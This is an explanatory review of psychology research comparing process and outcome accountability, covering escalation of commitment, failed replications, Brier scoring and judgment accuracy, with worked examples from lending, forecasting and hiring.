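# Process accountability versus outcome accountability in organizations and forecasting

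## What does it mean to be accountable for process or for outcomes?

People whose work is making judgments can be held accountable for process or for outcomes. Under process accountability, the evaluator (the person or body they answer to) considers how they reached a decision and disregards how it turned out, while under outcome accountability the evaluator considers only the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes disputes over this choice in schools, auditing, health care and intelligence analysis. The same choice arises in judging forecasters of AI progress or assessors of AI risk, whose results may arrive years late or never.

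Suppose a bakery applies for a bank loan. The loan officer reads three years of accounts, checks the owner's credit history, compares the bakery with similar shops that have borrowed before, and estimates the chance of default at about 5%. The bank makes the loan. Eight months later the city digs up the street to replace a sewer, customers stop coming, and the bakery defaults. A process evaluator finds the checks in order and the estimate reasonable, and rates the decision as good, while an outcome evaluator rates it as bad because the bank lost money.

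A colleague approves a loan to a restaurant after a pleasant lunch with its owner, without checking its accounts, and the restaurant repays everything on time. The colleague would be judged badly under process accountability but well under outcome accountability.

| | The borrower repays | The borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful decision** | Both evaluators approve | The bakery: the process evaluator approves, the outcome evaluator does not |
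| **Careless decision** | The restaurant: the outcome evaluator approves, the process evaluator does not | Neither evaluator approves |

The evaluators disagree only about the careful officer who was unlucky and the careless one who was lucky, and they disagree more often when chance has more effect on results. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers worry particularly about lucky carelessness. An agency that rewards only accuracy may promote analysts who handle evidence carelessly but have recently been right about something important.

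Companies are judged on both process and outcomes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) note in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that the legal test of a business decision is whether managers made it on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. In the working-paper version, they also point out that shareholders may sell the stock of a poorly performing company whether or not its managers are to blame.

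### What counts as accountability

Psychologists mostly use a definition from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock: accountability is the expectation, stated or unstated, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. *An accountability account*, a later review by Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), specifies that people expect that an audience whose opinion matters may evaluate them, that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation, and that they may have to explain themselves. This expectation is enough to change behavior, even if the evaluation never takes place. Tetlock and Mellers put the same idea as a question for whoever designs the system: who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences?

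Some definitions of accountability don't require people to explain themselves. Sluga's dissertation on judgment under accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, therefore distinguishes a narrow sense, in which giving an account is essential, from a broad sense, which requires only evaluation with consequences. A salesperson on pure commission whom nobody ever asks about method is accountable only in the broad sense. In everyday life, people who are accountable in the broad sense are usually accountable in the narrow sense too, since almost any boss can ask for an explanation. In experiments, the researcher decides whether anyone will ask, so participants can be accountable in the broad sense alone.

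### Tight rules, loose rules and hybrids

Process accountability varies in how much the evaluator prescribes. In the strictest form, the evaluator sets out every step and checks that each one happened. A loan officer, for example, fills in a form, computes the required ratios and signs each line. Under the loosest form, the officer knows only that someone will ask for the reasoning behind the loan, and doesn't know what that person considers good reasoning.

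Much professional work falls between process and outcome accountability. In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence issued standards for analysts, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce as an example of process accountability. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations where appropriate, and explain any change from earlier assessments. They remain free to choose their methods and conclusions. They are also expected to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and can be checked only in retrospect.

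Patil and colleagues observe that most laboratory studies have used loose process accountability, deliberately hiding what the evaluator regards as a good procedure, while people in organizations usually know which procedures their superiors approve of. People who cannot guess what the evaluator favors have a reason to prepare for any objection, whereas those who know the approved method can simply follow it, even when it is a poor one. A benefit found in the laboratory may therefore shrink or vanish in an organization that prescribes its procedures in detail.

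Most real systems are hybrids that judge people on both process and outcome. In these systems, good results need not make up for a bad process, as they could if the two were simply averaged. Tetlock and Mellers describe a scheme from finance, risk-adjusted return on capital, that limits the risks traders may take with the firm's money and pays them for the returns they earn within those limits. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can lose the job for it.

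### The usual case for each side

Supporters of process accountability argue first that it is fairer to judge people on what they can control. The loan officer can decide to read the accounts but cannot control the sewer, so an evaluator who punishes the officer for the default is punishing bad luck. Patil and colleagues report a second argument from health care, that clinicians can see from a process measure which practice to change, but may not be able to tell from a bad result alone. Tetlock and Mellers add that analysts who fear blame for events outside their control may stay close to the consensus forecast, reasoning that their employer cannot fire everyone.

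The argument for outcome accountability starts from what an organization wants. A bank wants loans that borrowers repay, and careful files are a means to that. People tend to focus on what they are evaluated on, so if careful files don't lead to good loans, employees judged on process will still produce careful files. Outcome accountability leaves the method open, so people can find a better one than the manual contains. Tetlock and Mellers think it can also protect dissenters. An analyst whom colleagues dismiss as sloppy for holding an unpopular view has some defense if the agency tracks accuracy and the view proves right. Outcomes are also often easier to evaluate, because anyone can see whether a borrower repaid, while judging the quality of someone's reasoning takes time and skill. Sluga cautions that these advantages assume the organization can measure the outcome it cares about, and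 that a poor substitute measure may distort behavior as badly as a poor procedure does.

### How experimenters create each condition

In a typical experiment, everyone does the same task, and only the instructions about evaluation differ. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, used a task that Sluga later repeated with the same instructions. Participants play a marketing manager who predicts the popularity of phones for elderly people. The phones differ in color, size, shape and keyboard layout, and after each prediction in the learning phase, participants see the phone's actual popularity. Before starting, the process group learns that one phone will appear again at the end, that they will have to justify how they could determine its popularity, and that they will be evaluated only on the quality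 of their argument. The outcome group learns that they will be evaluated only on the accuracy of their predictions. Members of both groups have a chance at a cash bonus that depends on their evaluation.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote a more demanding process instruction. Their participants estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were, and after randomly chosen trials had to explain the estimate in writing "so that another person is able to reproduce your judgment". The more closely that person reproduced the judgment, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. All participants also earned points for accurate estimates, so even the process group was rewarded partly for outcomes. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

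Outcome instructions differ in whether participants must explain themselves. Sluga describes an investment experiment in which participants playing managers were told they would be rated only on how close their choice came to the best available one, and were not asked to explain anything. In a negotiation experiment, outcome-accountable participants had to write a report on the deal they had struck and whether their company could accept it. The negotiators were accountable in the narrow sense and the investors only in the broad one, but the literature calls both groups outcome-accountable.

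Sluga studied a hybrid of the two using puzzles in which matchsticks form a false equation in Roman numerals and the solver must make it true by moving one match. For example, IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III. One group's bonus depended on how clearly and fully they described their strategy, another's on how many puzzles they solved, and a third's on both. A fourth group received no instruction about evaluation. Without such a control group, a result in which process-accountable people beat outcome-accountable people could mean that process accountability helps or that outcome accountability hurts.

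The wording can also convey messages the experimenter did not intend. Patil and colleagues contrast politely asking people to explain their conclusions with telling them they will be required to do so. They suspect that past studies treated process groups, who were promised an interview about their thinking, with more respect than outcome groups, who often just received a bonus for the right answer. If so, part of the apparent benefit of process accountability comes from feeling valued.

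### Two measures: the Brier score and Cohen's d

When the judgments are probability forecasts, an outcome evaluator needs a way to score them. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible answer to a question, take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, and so a 25% chance of not happening, and the event happens:

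(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

Lower is better. Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 either way, and one who is certain scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, the worst possible result. (Another version counts only one of the two squares and runs from 0 to 1, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.)

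The errors are squared to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes in a 75% chance and reports 75% can expect an average score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.42, a worse result. In general, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q equals p. The score still measures outcomes, so it has the same weakness as in the bakery case. An excellent 75% forecast scores 1.125 one time in four. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck.

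Cohen's d compares two groups by dividing the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one group of forecasters averages a Brier score of 0.30, another averages 0.35, and the standard deviation is 0.25, then d is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random member of the better group beats a random member of the other about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 64% of the time when d is 0.5.

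### What the popular summary leaves out

Managers often hear that they should judge process. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020), an article written for managers, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes. Patil and colleagues agree that experiments generally favor process accountability. However, de Langhe and colleagues found an advantage for it in elemental tasks, where each cue adds its own fixed amount to the right answer, but not in configural tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. When Sluga repeated the elemental version, the difference was about half as large and the statistical evidence much weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their process with people who did not, and found no gain in accuracy in either kind of task. Independent replications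 of this work are scarce. In a ten-month tournament on world events, outcome-accountable forecasters did better than process-accountable ones.

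## Does being judged on outcomes make people defensive and slow to abandon failing projects?

One argument for process accountability is that it should make managers more willing to abandon failing projects. Suppose a manager approved a new product two years ago and it is selling poorly. If the manager's evaluation depends on the product's success, stopping now makes the failure final, while spending more preserves a chance of a good result. If the evaluation depends only on how carefully the manager reasons, stopping for good reasons won't hurt it. Outcome accountability should therefore increase escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into something after evidence that it is failing, and process accountability should reduce it. An experiment in 1992 found this pattern, and reviewers have cited it ever since. In 2021 another team published two attempts to reproduce the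 result, in which neither kind of accountability made any difference.

### Three ways of coping with an evaluator

The argument draws on the social contingency model, which Philip Tetlock proposed in 1985. The model assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to get it with little mental effort. How they seek approval depends on whether they know what the evaluator thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

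When people know the evaluator's views and have no position to defend, the easiest course is to agree. A loan officer whose manager distrusts restaurants, for example, can avoid hours of analysis by adopting the same view. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that some people shift toward their audience's views without noticing, while others do so deliberately and return to their original views once the audience has gone.

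When people don't know the evaluator's views, they can't simply agree with them, so they prepare for possible objections by looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. But once they have committed to a position, changing it would make them look weak, so they put most of their effort into defensive bolstering, generating reasons for what they have already said or done.

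In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three predictions on 325 participants. They asked for opinions on four political issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's politics, while others knew the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

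The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person considers and how well they connect them. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone who wanted the worst criminals executed but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of when each consideration should prevail. The averages were as follows.

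| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who had not yet taken a position wrote the most complex thoughts when they did not know what their listener believed, as the model predicts. Among those who had, participants who expected a conversation wrote simpler thoughts than anonymous ones, although the difference was borderline for those expecting a conservative. Anonymous participants scored about the same before and after taking a position, so thinking became simpler only when people had both taken a position and expected to answer for it.

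Participants also shifted toward their listener's views. On an opinion scale where 7 was the most liberal answer, anonymous participants averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal listener 5.5, and those expecting a conservative 4.4. These shifts appeared only among people who had written down their thoughts first. That doesn't quite fit the model, because an effortless reflex to agree should have appeared without that time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the participants had tried to see the issues as their listener would, which takes some work.

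The scores in the table measure complexity, not accuracy, and even the highest average is near the bottom of the scale. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about failing projects, because every accountable participant expected to explain an opinion, and none of these opinions had a result that could turn out well or badly. Applying the model to outcome accountability requires assuming that answering for a bad result is like answering for a position one has already taken, because the decision behind the result can no longer change. Patil and colleagues report a related idea from other psychologists, that outcome accountability may raise stress until thinking becomes rigid, while people under process accountability feel safe as long as they can defend their procedure.

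In organizations, people often know what their evaluators want to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among account managers, researchers and creative staff from real agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when several conditions are all met. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the evaluator's views. They must also believe that the evaluator cares about accuracy, is more interested in their reasoning than in a particular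 result, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

An evaluator's interest in process is therefore only one of several conditions. A process review fails at least two of the others if everyone knows the opinions of the director running it and the team has already announced its plan. Outcome accountability can meet some of these conditions. For example, forecasters who will be scored on their predictions of a future event have no evaluator's opinion to copy, and they have no position to defend until they submit their first forecast.

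### How people come to throw good money after bad

The standard experiment on escalation is in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), where 240 business students played an executive at a company with two main divisions. Half chose which division would receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

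The students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the chosen division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Giving money to a struggling division is not in itself a mistake, because the division may need it. But students who had chosen the failing division gave it over $3 million more than students who had inherited it, even though both groups read the same figures. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people keep investing to show themselves and others that they were right to begin.

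Later attempts to reproduce this effect have had uneven results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result from preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their plans and analyses in advance. Białek and colleagues tried to reproduce Staw's finding with 365 participants in 2021 and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects instead. In 2022 Schultze and Schulz-Hardt examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation and obtained mixed results.

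These results complicate tests of accountability. If participants in such scenarios hardly escalate, process accountability has little escalation to reduce, and an experiment may find no benefit even if one exists among managers who do escalate. Outcome accountability could still increase escalation, so low escalation cannot explain an experiment's failure to find that harm.

Some evidence suggests that an audience can make people persist. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which participants playing administrators were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. More recently, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reported two preregistered experiments on the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue something because one has already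 invested in it. In the second experiment, people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs a further test. Neither study separated accountability for process from accountability for outcomes.

### The 1992 experiment

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, made that separation. They wanted to know how to make decision makers more responsive to evidence that a project is losing money, and compared several techniques in a single experiment. Three of them reduced commitment to the losing course of action:

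- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker
- setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it
- evaluating people on their decision process instead of their outcomes

Outcome accountability, by contrast, tended to increase commitment. Both kinds of accountability involved an interview. Patil and colleagues group the experiment with others in which process-accountable participants expected to be asked how they had decided, and outcome-accountable participants expected to explain why they had succeeded or failed.

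Simonson and Staw's explanation, as summarized in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000), is that outcome accountability strengthens the need to justify an earlier investment, and putting in more money is a way of insisting that the investment was sound. On this account, process-accountable people have less to justify because they expect a good evaluation if they use a proper method, whatever happened before. Simonson and Staw also thought that process accountability made people more vigilant. However, they did not measure how participants were thinking, as Moser, Wolff and Soucek point out in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, so the explanation is inferred from what participants did with the money.

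The result became a standard citation. Tetlock and Mellers cited it in 2011 as evidence that accountability can increase defensiveness and escalation, and in 2014 Patil and colleagues put it first in their list of the benefits of process accountability. The result came from a single experiment, which no one had closely repeated by then.

### The failed replication

Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, planned to extend the 1992 finding by examining how the two kinds of accountability work in combination, as they do in hybrid systems. They first had to reproduce the original effects, so they kept their materials and procedure as close as they could to those of 1992. They found that process accountability did not reduce escalation and outcome accountability did not increase it.

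The theory could still be right if the first experiment had too few participants or if they did not take the evaluation seriously enough. The researchers addressed both possibilities in a second experiment, with a larger sample and a stronger accountability manipulation than the original. They again found no effect of either kind, and concluded that the two experiments call the robustness of the 1992 findings into question. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public catalogue of repeated studies, lists this as the only replication of *Deescalation strategies*.

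Two failures to find an effect are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because small effects take more participants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference between two groups (a Cohen's d of 0.5), an experimenter needs about 64 people in each group. For a small difference (0.2), the experimenter needs almost 400. Process accountability might therefore still reduce escalation slightly. But a slight reduction isn't enough to support the popular argument, because an organization that stops judging managers on results gives up the benefits of doing so.

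The context may also matter. Participants in 1992 may have read the same instructions differently from participants some thirty years later. A laboratory evaluation is also over within the hour, whereas a manager whose product fails may lose a promotion or a job, so outcome accountability could well cause escalation in a company even if it does not in a laboratory. That would not support the 1992 result, which also came from an experiment, but it does mean the question about companies is still open.

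Members of the same team had a similar experience with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Vieider had reported in 2009 that accountability reduces it. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. Neither had any effect in two experiments, and the team then repeated Vieider's original study. The effects of accountability may be more fragile than the older literature suggests, or this team's ways of making people feel accountable may not work well. Experiments from other laboratories could settle which explanation is right.

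### A trainee who keeps disappointing

In many escalation experiments, participants make one decision after one piece of bad news. Moser and colleagues suspected that this design misses something, because people in real projects receive bad news repeatedly and have to decide each time whether it is enough to stop. They recruited 93 students and analyzed data from 76, excluding those who had taken part in a similar study or had trouble with the language.

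The students played a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee called Max Mayer through a 22-month program with eight stages. At each stage, the manager saw an inbox with five or six items, most of them unfavorable, such as a note that Mayer's report was still missing. The manager could open any of the items, and then had to keep the trainee, dismiss him or transfer him to another department. Dismissal and transfer both counted as giving up.

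In the control group, a committee had selected Mayer. In the choice group, participants learned that they had selected him themselves. Participants in the process-accountable group had also selected him and expected to explain the quality of their decision process to a committee of experts from headquarters. No group was accountable for outcomes, so the experiment cannot show whether outcome accountability makes people persist.

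On average, participants kept Mayer until the fourth stage, and the choice group kept him longest. At any given stage, the control group's odds of keeping him were a little under half the choice group's, which is the responsibility effect Staw had found. Process-accountable participants fell between the two groups, and the difference showed mainly after the third stage.

But the evidence that process accountability helps is thin. The effects on persistence were small by conventional standards, and the experiment had only a 45% chance of detecting small effects. The difference between the choice group and the other two groups combined was just short of statistically significant over the whole program (p = 0.07) and was significant only for the later stages (p = 0.03). That comparison pools the process-accountable participants with the control group, so part of the difference comes from people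 who had not selected Mayer. The process instructions also told participants to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments, and some may have followed this advice without thinking about the committee.

Records of which items people opened are more informative. Participants in all groups leaned toward unfavorable items at first and became more inclined toward favorable ones later. Process-accountable participants were much less likely than the choice group to favor good news about Mayer, especially early on. People who favored good news tended to keep him longer.

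Process accountability improved the search for information early on but didn't change decisions until late. Moser and colleagues attribute the delay to the time it takes to learn about a trainee. One missing report proves little, so a manager who wants good evidence has to keep the trainee for a while. Some persistence is therefore reasonable, and a conscientious manager may persist longer than a hasty one. But each decision to keep the trainee is also a further commitment that the manager may later want to justify, so the waiting that careful judgment requires can itself lead to escalation.

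### Investors who nearly won

Markman and Tetlock compared process and outcome accountability in an experiment on near misses. They assigned 51 psychology students to three groups of 17. One group answered anonymously. The outcome-accountable group expected an interview about their performance, which the experimenter would compare with other students' performance. The process-accountable group expected to justify how and why they had made their decisions and to be scored on the quality of their reasoning.

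In each of four rounds, students chose between two companies' stocks and then watched a year of prices on a screen. The chosen stock always started and ended at $50, so the other stock's final price determined whether the student had won or lost, and whether clearly or narrowly. After each round, the students imagined having $1,000 to divide between the same two companies. The table shows how much they put into the stock they had originally chosen.

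| | Lost clearly (other stock at $80) | Lost narrowly (other stock at $50.50) | Won narrowly (other stock at $49.50) | Won clearly (other stock at $20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not accountable** | $303 | $365 | $782 | $849 |
| **Outcome-accountable** | $209 | $278 | $793 | $883 |
| **Process-accountable** | $349 | $476 | $523 | $874 |

Outcome-accountable students treated narrow wins and losses almost like clear ones. Process-accountable students divided their money almost evenly after a close finish. Compared with outcome-accountable students, they also rated their decisions as worse after narrowly winning and better after narrowly losing. To explain this, Markman and Tetlock argue that people who have to defend their reasoning dwell on what nearly happened because an evaluator might ask about it, while people who answer for results compare what happened with what might have been.

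The process-accountable response seems more sensible here, since two stocks that finish 50 cents apart have performed about equally well. But this benefit differs from the one Simonson and Staw described. The outcome-accountable students put the least money into the stocks that had lost. After a narrow loss, they reinvested about $200 less than the process-accountable students, a statistically significant difference. If outcome accountability made people cling to failing choices, we would expect them to have put in the most.

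This result doesn't refute the escalation claim, because the task lacked much of what is supposed to cause escalation. The money was imaginary, the students had put nothing into their first choice, and they could switch without abandoning a project. With 17 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. It does show that people who answer for results are sometimes quick to drop an option that does badly. A fund manager whose bonus depends on this year's return may sell a disappointing stock too early because of a difference in performance that means little.

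### How much of the escalation claim survives

The claim that outcome accountability makes people slow to abandon failing projects is now unsupported, though not disproved. Two closely matched experiments failed to reproduce the only experimental result that directly supported it, so it is a poor basis for designing an evaluation system. The evidence that process accountability helps people stop is slightly better, because the trainee experiment found less biased reading and somewhat earlier exits. But that experiment was small, and only the 1992 study supports the larger claims that the effect is strong and that it appears after a single setback. Separate experiments test whether process accountability makes judgments more accurate.

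The evidence for defensiveness is stronger, but outcome accountability is not its only cause. In the 1989 study, the participants who wrote the simplest thoughts had taken a position and expected to justify it in conversation, though no result was at stake. A manager who has defended a plan to a process committee is in much the same situation as one who has promised the board a profit. When people decide whether to give up a product or a line of research, the timing and audience of their commitment may therefore matter more than whether they are judged on process or outcomes.

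Simonson and Staw's minimum targets fit this idea, because the manager commits to a stopping point before there is a failure to defend. The replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues concerned accountability, so it gives no reason to doubt the targets, though it does give some reason to repeat the test of them before relying on it.

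## Does being judged on process make judgments more accurate?

In several experiments, people who expected to explain their reasoning judged more accurately than people who answered only for results. The advantage is clearest in tasks where a simple rule gives the right answer. It often disappears when researchers compare process-accountable people with people who are not accountable at all. An organization has a reason to spend time reviewing how its people reason if process accountability improves their thinking. But the advantage may exist only because outcome accountability makes thinking worse, in which case the organization could get the same improvement by no longer judging people on results.

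### Judging strangers and job applicants

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, ran experiments in which participants estimated the probability that strangers held particular attitudes. The researchers examined calibration, discrimination and scatter separately. People are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements they call 70% likely are true. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Scatter is variation in their estimates that is unrelated to whether the statements are true.

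Random variation makes a person's estimates less accurate even when the average estimate is sensible. Suppose ten strangers all support a new tax, and one judge gives each of them a 70% chance of supporting it. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, this judge scores 0.18. A second judge also averages 70%, but gives half the strangers 50% and the other half 90% for no good reason. Those estimates score 0.5 and 0.02, so the inconsistency alone raises the second judge's average score to 0.26.

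Outcome accountability added scatter to participants' judgments. Process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second. It also led participants to use more of the information they had, which helped only when the information was relevant. For example, a stranger's age may help predict their view of pensions and their height does not, but someone preparing to answer questions may use both.

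Sluga summarizes the result as showing that probability judgments were more accurate under process accountability than under outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the paper on cartoon bugs, emphasize that process accountability did not make judgments more accurate overall and improved only calibration or discrimination. Both descriptions can be correct if much of the gap between the groups arose because outcome accountability made judgments worse.

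Another experiment suggests how that harm could arise. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who gave participants a simple rule for a task that depended partly on chance. Participants who were accountable for accuracy followed the rule less and tried to find something better. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity, and it might do so where a better method exists. But if the rule is right 70% of the time and nothing beats it, someone who departs from it at random in 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

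In *Effects of procedure and outcome accountability on interview validity*, Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) asked participants to judge people from interviews and checked how well these judgments predicted supervisors' ratings of the same people's work. Process accountability made participants more attentive and their judgments more valid. The comparison with supervisors' ratings is a strength of the experiment because it connects laboratory judgments with performance in real jobs.

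Having to justify a hiring decision can also introduce errors. Imagine an employer choosing between Ana, who has more experience, and Ben, who has a better test score. A third applicant, Carl, has the same experience as Ben and a slightly lower score. Carl's application should not affect the choice between the other two, but it often makes Ben look more attractive, because Ben is clearly better than Carl. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which process-accountable people showed this effect. Ben's advantage over Carl is easy to explain to an evaluator, even though it is no reason to prefer Ben to Ana.

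### When cues add up and when they don't

Such mixed results may depend on whether the task is elemental, with cues that each add a fixed amount, or configural, with cues that change one another's meaning. Here are invented popularity scores for four phones in each kind of task.

| Phone | Elemental task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|
| Small and red | 2 | 8 |
| Small and blue | 6 | 3 |
| Large and red | 5 | 2 |
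| Large and blue | 9 | 9 |

In the elemental column, popularity starts at 2, blue always adds 4, and large size always adds 3. Anyone who has seen the first three phones can therefore work out the popularity of the last.

The same reasoning fails in the configural column, where being blue lowers a small phone's popularity by 5 and raises a large phone's by 7. Someone who had seen the first three phones and assumed fixed effects would predict −3 for the large blue phone, which scores 9. The best additive rule for this column predicts 5 for every red phone and 6 for every blue one, and it misses all four scores by 3 points.

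Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning such tasks. In cue abstraction, people work out how much each cue contributes and add up the contributions. In exemplar memory, they recall similar cases and base their answer on those. A teacher grading essays might give points for argument and style, or compare each essay with remembered ones that earned an A or a C. Cue abstraction works well in elemental tasks, but people usually do better with exemplar memory in configural tasks.

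### Phones and bugs

De Langhe and colleagues expected process accountability to help people who judge by applying a rule, but not people who judge by recalling similar cases. Someone who expects to defend a method has a reason to work out a rule and apply it consistently. Recalling similar cases is largely automatic, so extra effort may do little to improve it. In their three studies, process accountability had an advantage over outcome accountability only in elemental tasks, which fits this reasoning.

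The effect of accountability also depended on how analytically participants had approached the task, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. Participants who scored low applied a rule more consistently when they were process-accountable. This may be because process accountability mainly prompts people to do what more analytical thinkers do without prompting.

Patil and colleagues write in their handbook chapter that outcome accountability "increased performance on configural tasks", but De Langhe and colleagues report no such gain. In *Contingencies*, a 2011 dissertation that includes the same three studies, De Langhe compares both kinds of task and attributes the pattern to process accountability helping with rules, not to outcome accountability helping with examples. Sluga also describes accuracy in the configural task as very similar under the two kinds of accountability.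 If outcome accountability did improve configural performance, organizations would have a reason to judge complex work on outcomes, but the published result gives them no reason to prefer either kind for accuracy.

Sluga's own replication stayed close to the original, drawing participants from the same pool and asking one of the original researchers to review the materials. In one version, as in the original, all four features of the phones mattered. Sluga added a second version in which only two did, because real-world information is often useless and earlier research had suggested that process accountability might make people more susceptible to irrelevant details.

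Besides the smaller, less certain advantage in accuracy, Sluga found that process-accountable participants reported thinking more analytically, though this effect was also uncertain and about half its original size. They also had somewhat more explicit knowledge of the task, such as which features mattered and whether blue phones were more popular than red ones. Both groups were about equally good at judging how likely their predictions were to be close, so Sluga did not replicate the better calibration that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found.

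Experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a benefit from process accountability. They compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. In the first experiment, 144 participants estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The task was configural, meaning that these cues multiplied each other's effects. Participants made 250 judgments with feedback, and the justification group had to explain 20 of these, chosen at random. Participants then judged 15 new bugs four times each without feedback. The researchers expected justification to reduce accuracy by pushing people toward rules. In the second experiment, with 110 participants, the cues' effects added up, and the researchers expected justification to help.

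Neither prediction held. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. When participants judged new bugs in the elemental task, the data were about 11 times as probable if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy. In the configural task, the Bayes factor in favor of no difference was about 5.5. Justification did not change strategies either. With or without it, most participants relied on remembered examples in the configural task and on a rule in the elemental one.

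Two raters judged how much useful information the participants' written explanations contained. Neither these ratings nor the presence of actual reasons predicted who had learned the task well. Many participants described the bug without explaining why it should be poisonous. Participants were slightly less confident just after writing an explanation, so the request may have made them doubt their judgments without helping them improve.

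Two features of the design could have hidden a benefit of process accountability. Participants explained only 8% of their judgments during training, which may not have been enough to change how they worked. The payments for accuracy also gave the comparison group some outcome accountability. Still, if such payments harm judgment and process accountability repairs the harm, the justification group should have done better than the comparison group, but it did not.

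### Deciding how much to invest

The phone and bug tasks have four cues and give immediate feedback. In *How accountability type influences information search processes and decision quality*, Dalla Via, van Rinsum and Perego (2019) used a task closer to a business decision. As van Rinsum describes it, 83 students played a manager at a clothing retailer that had tested longer opening hours for a year, hoping to please customers. They received a balanced scorecard, a report that sets financial results beside measures such as customer satisfaction and on-time deliveries. They then chose how much to invest in continuing the project, from nothing to €100,000. A correct analysis gave €52,000, above which the company would begin to lose money.

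Outcome-accountable participants were judged only on how close they came to that amount, while process-accountable participants had to justify their decision in writing and were judged on the quality of their reasoning. Half of each group also received a diagram showing how one measure affected the next, for example how on-time deliveries affected customer satisfaction, which in turn affected operating income.

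About 33% of process-accountable participants chose the best amount, compared with 5% of outcome-accountable participants who had no diagram. With the diagram, about 30% of outcome-accountable participants chose it. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so 5% is one person and 30% is about six. The difference between the process group and the outcome group without a diagram is probably too large to be chance, but these percentages are poor estimates of what would happen in a company.

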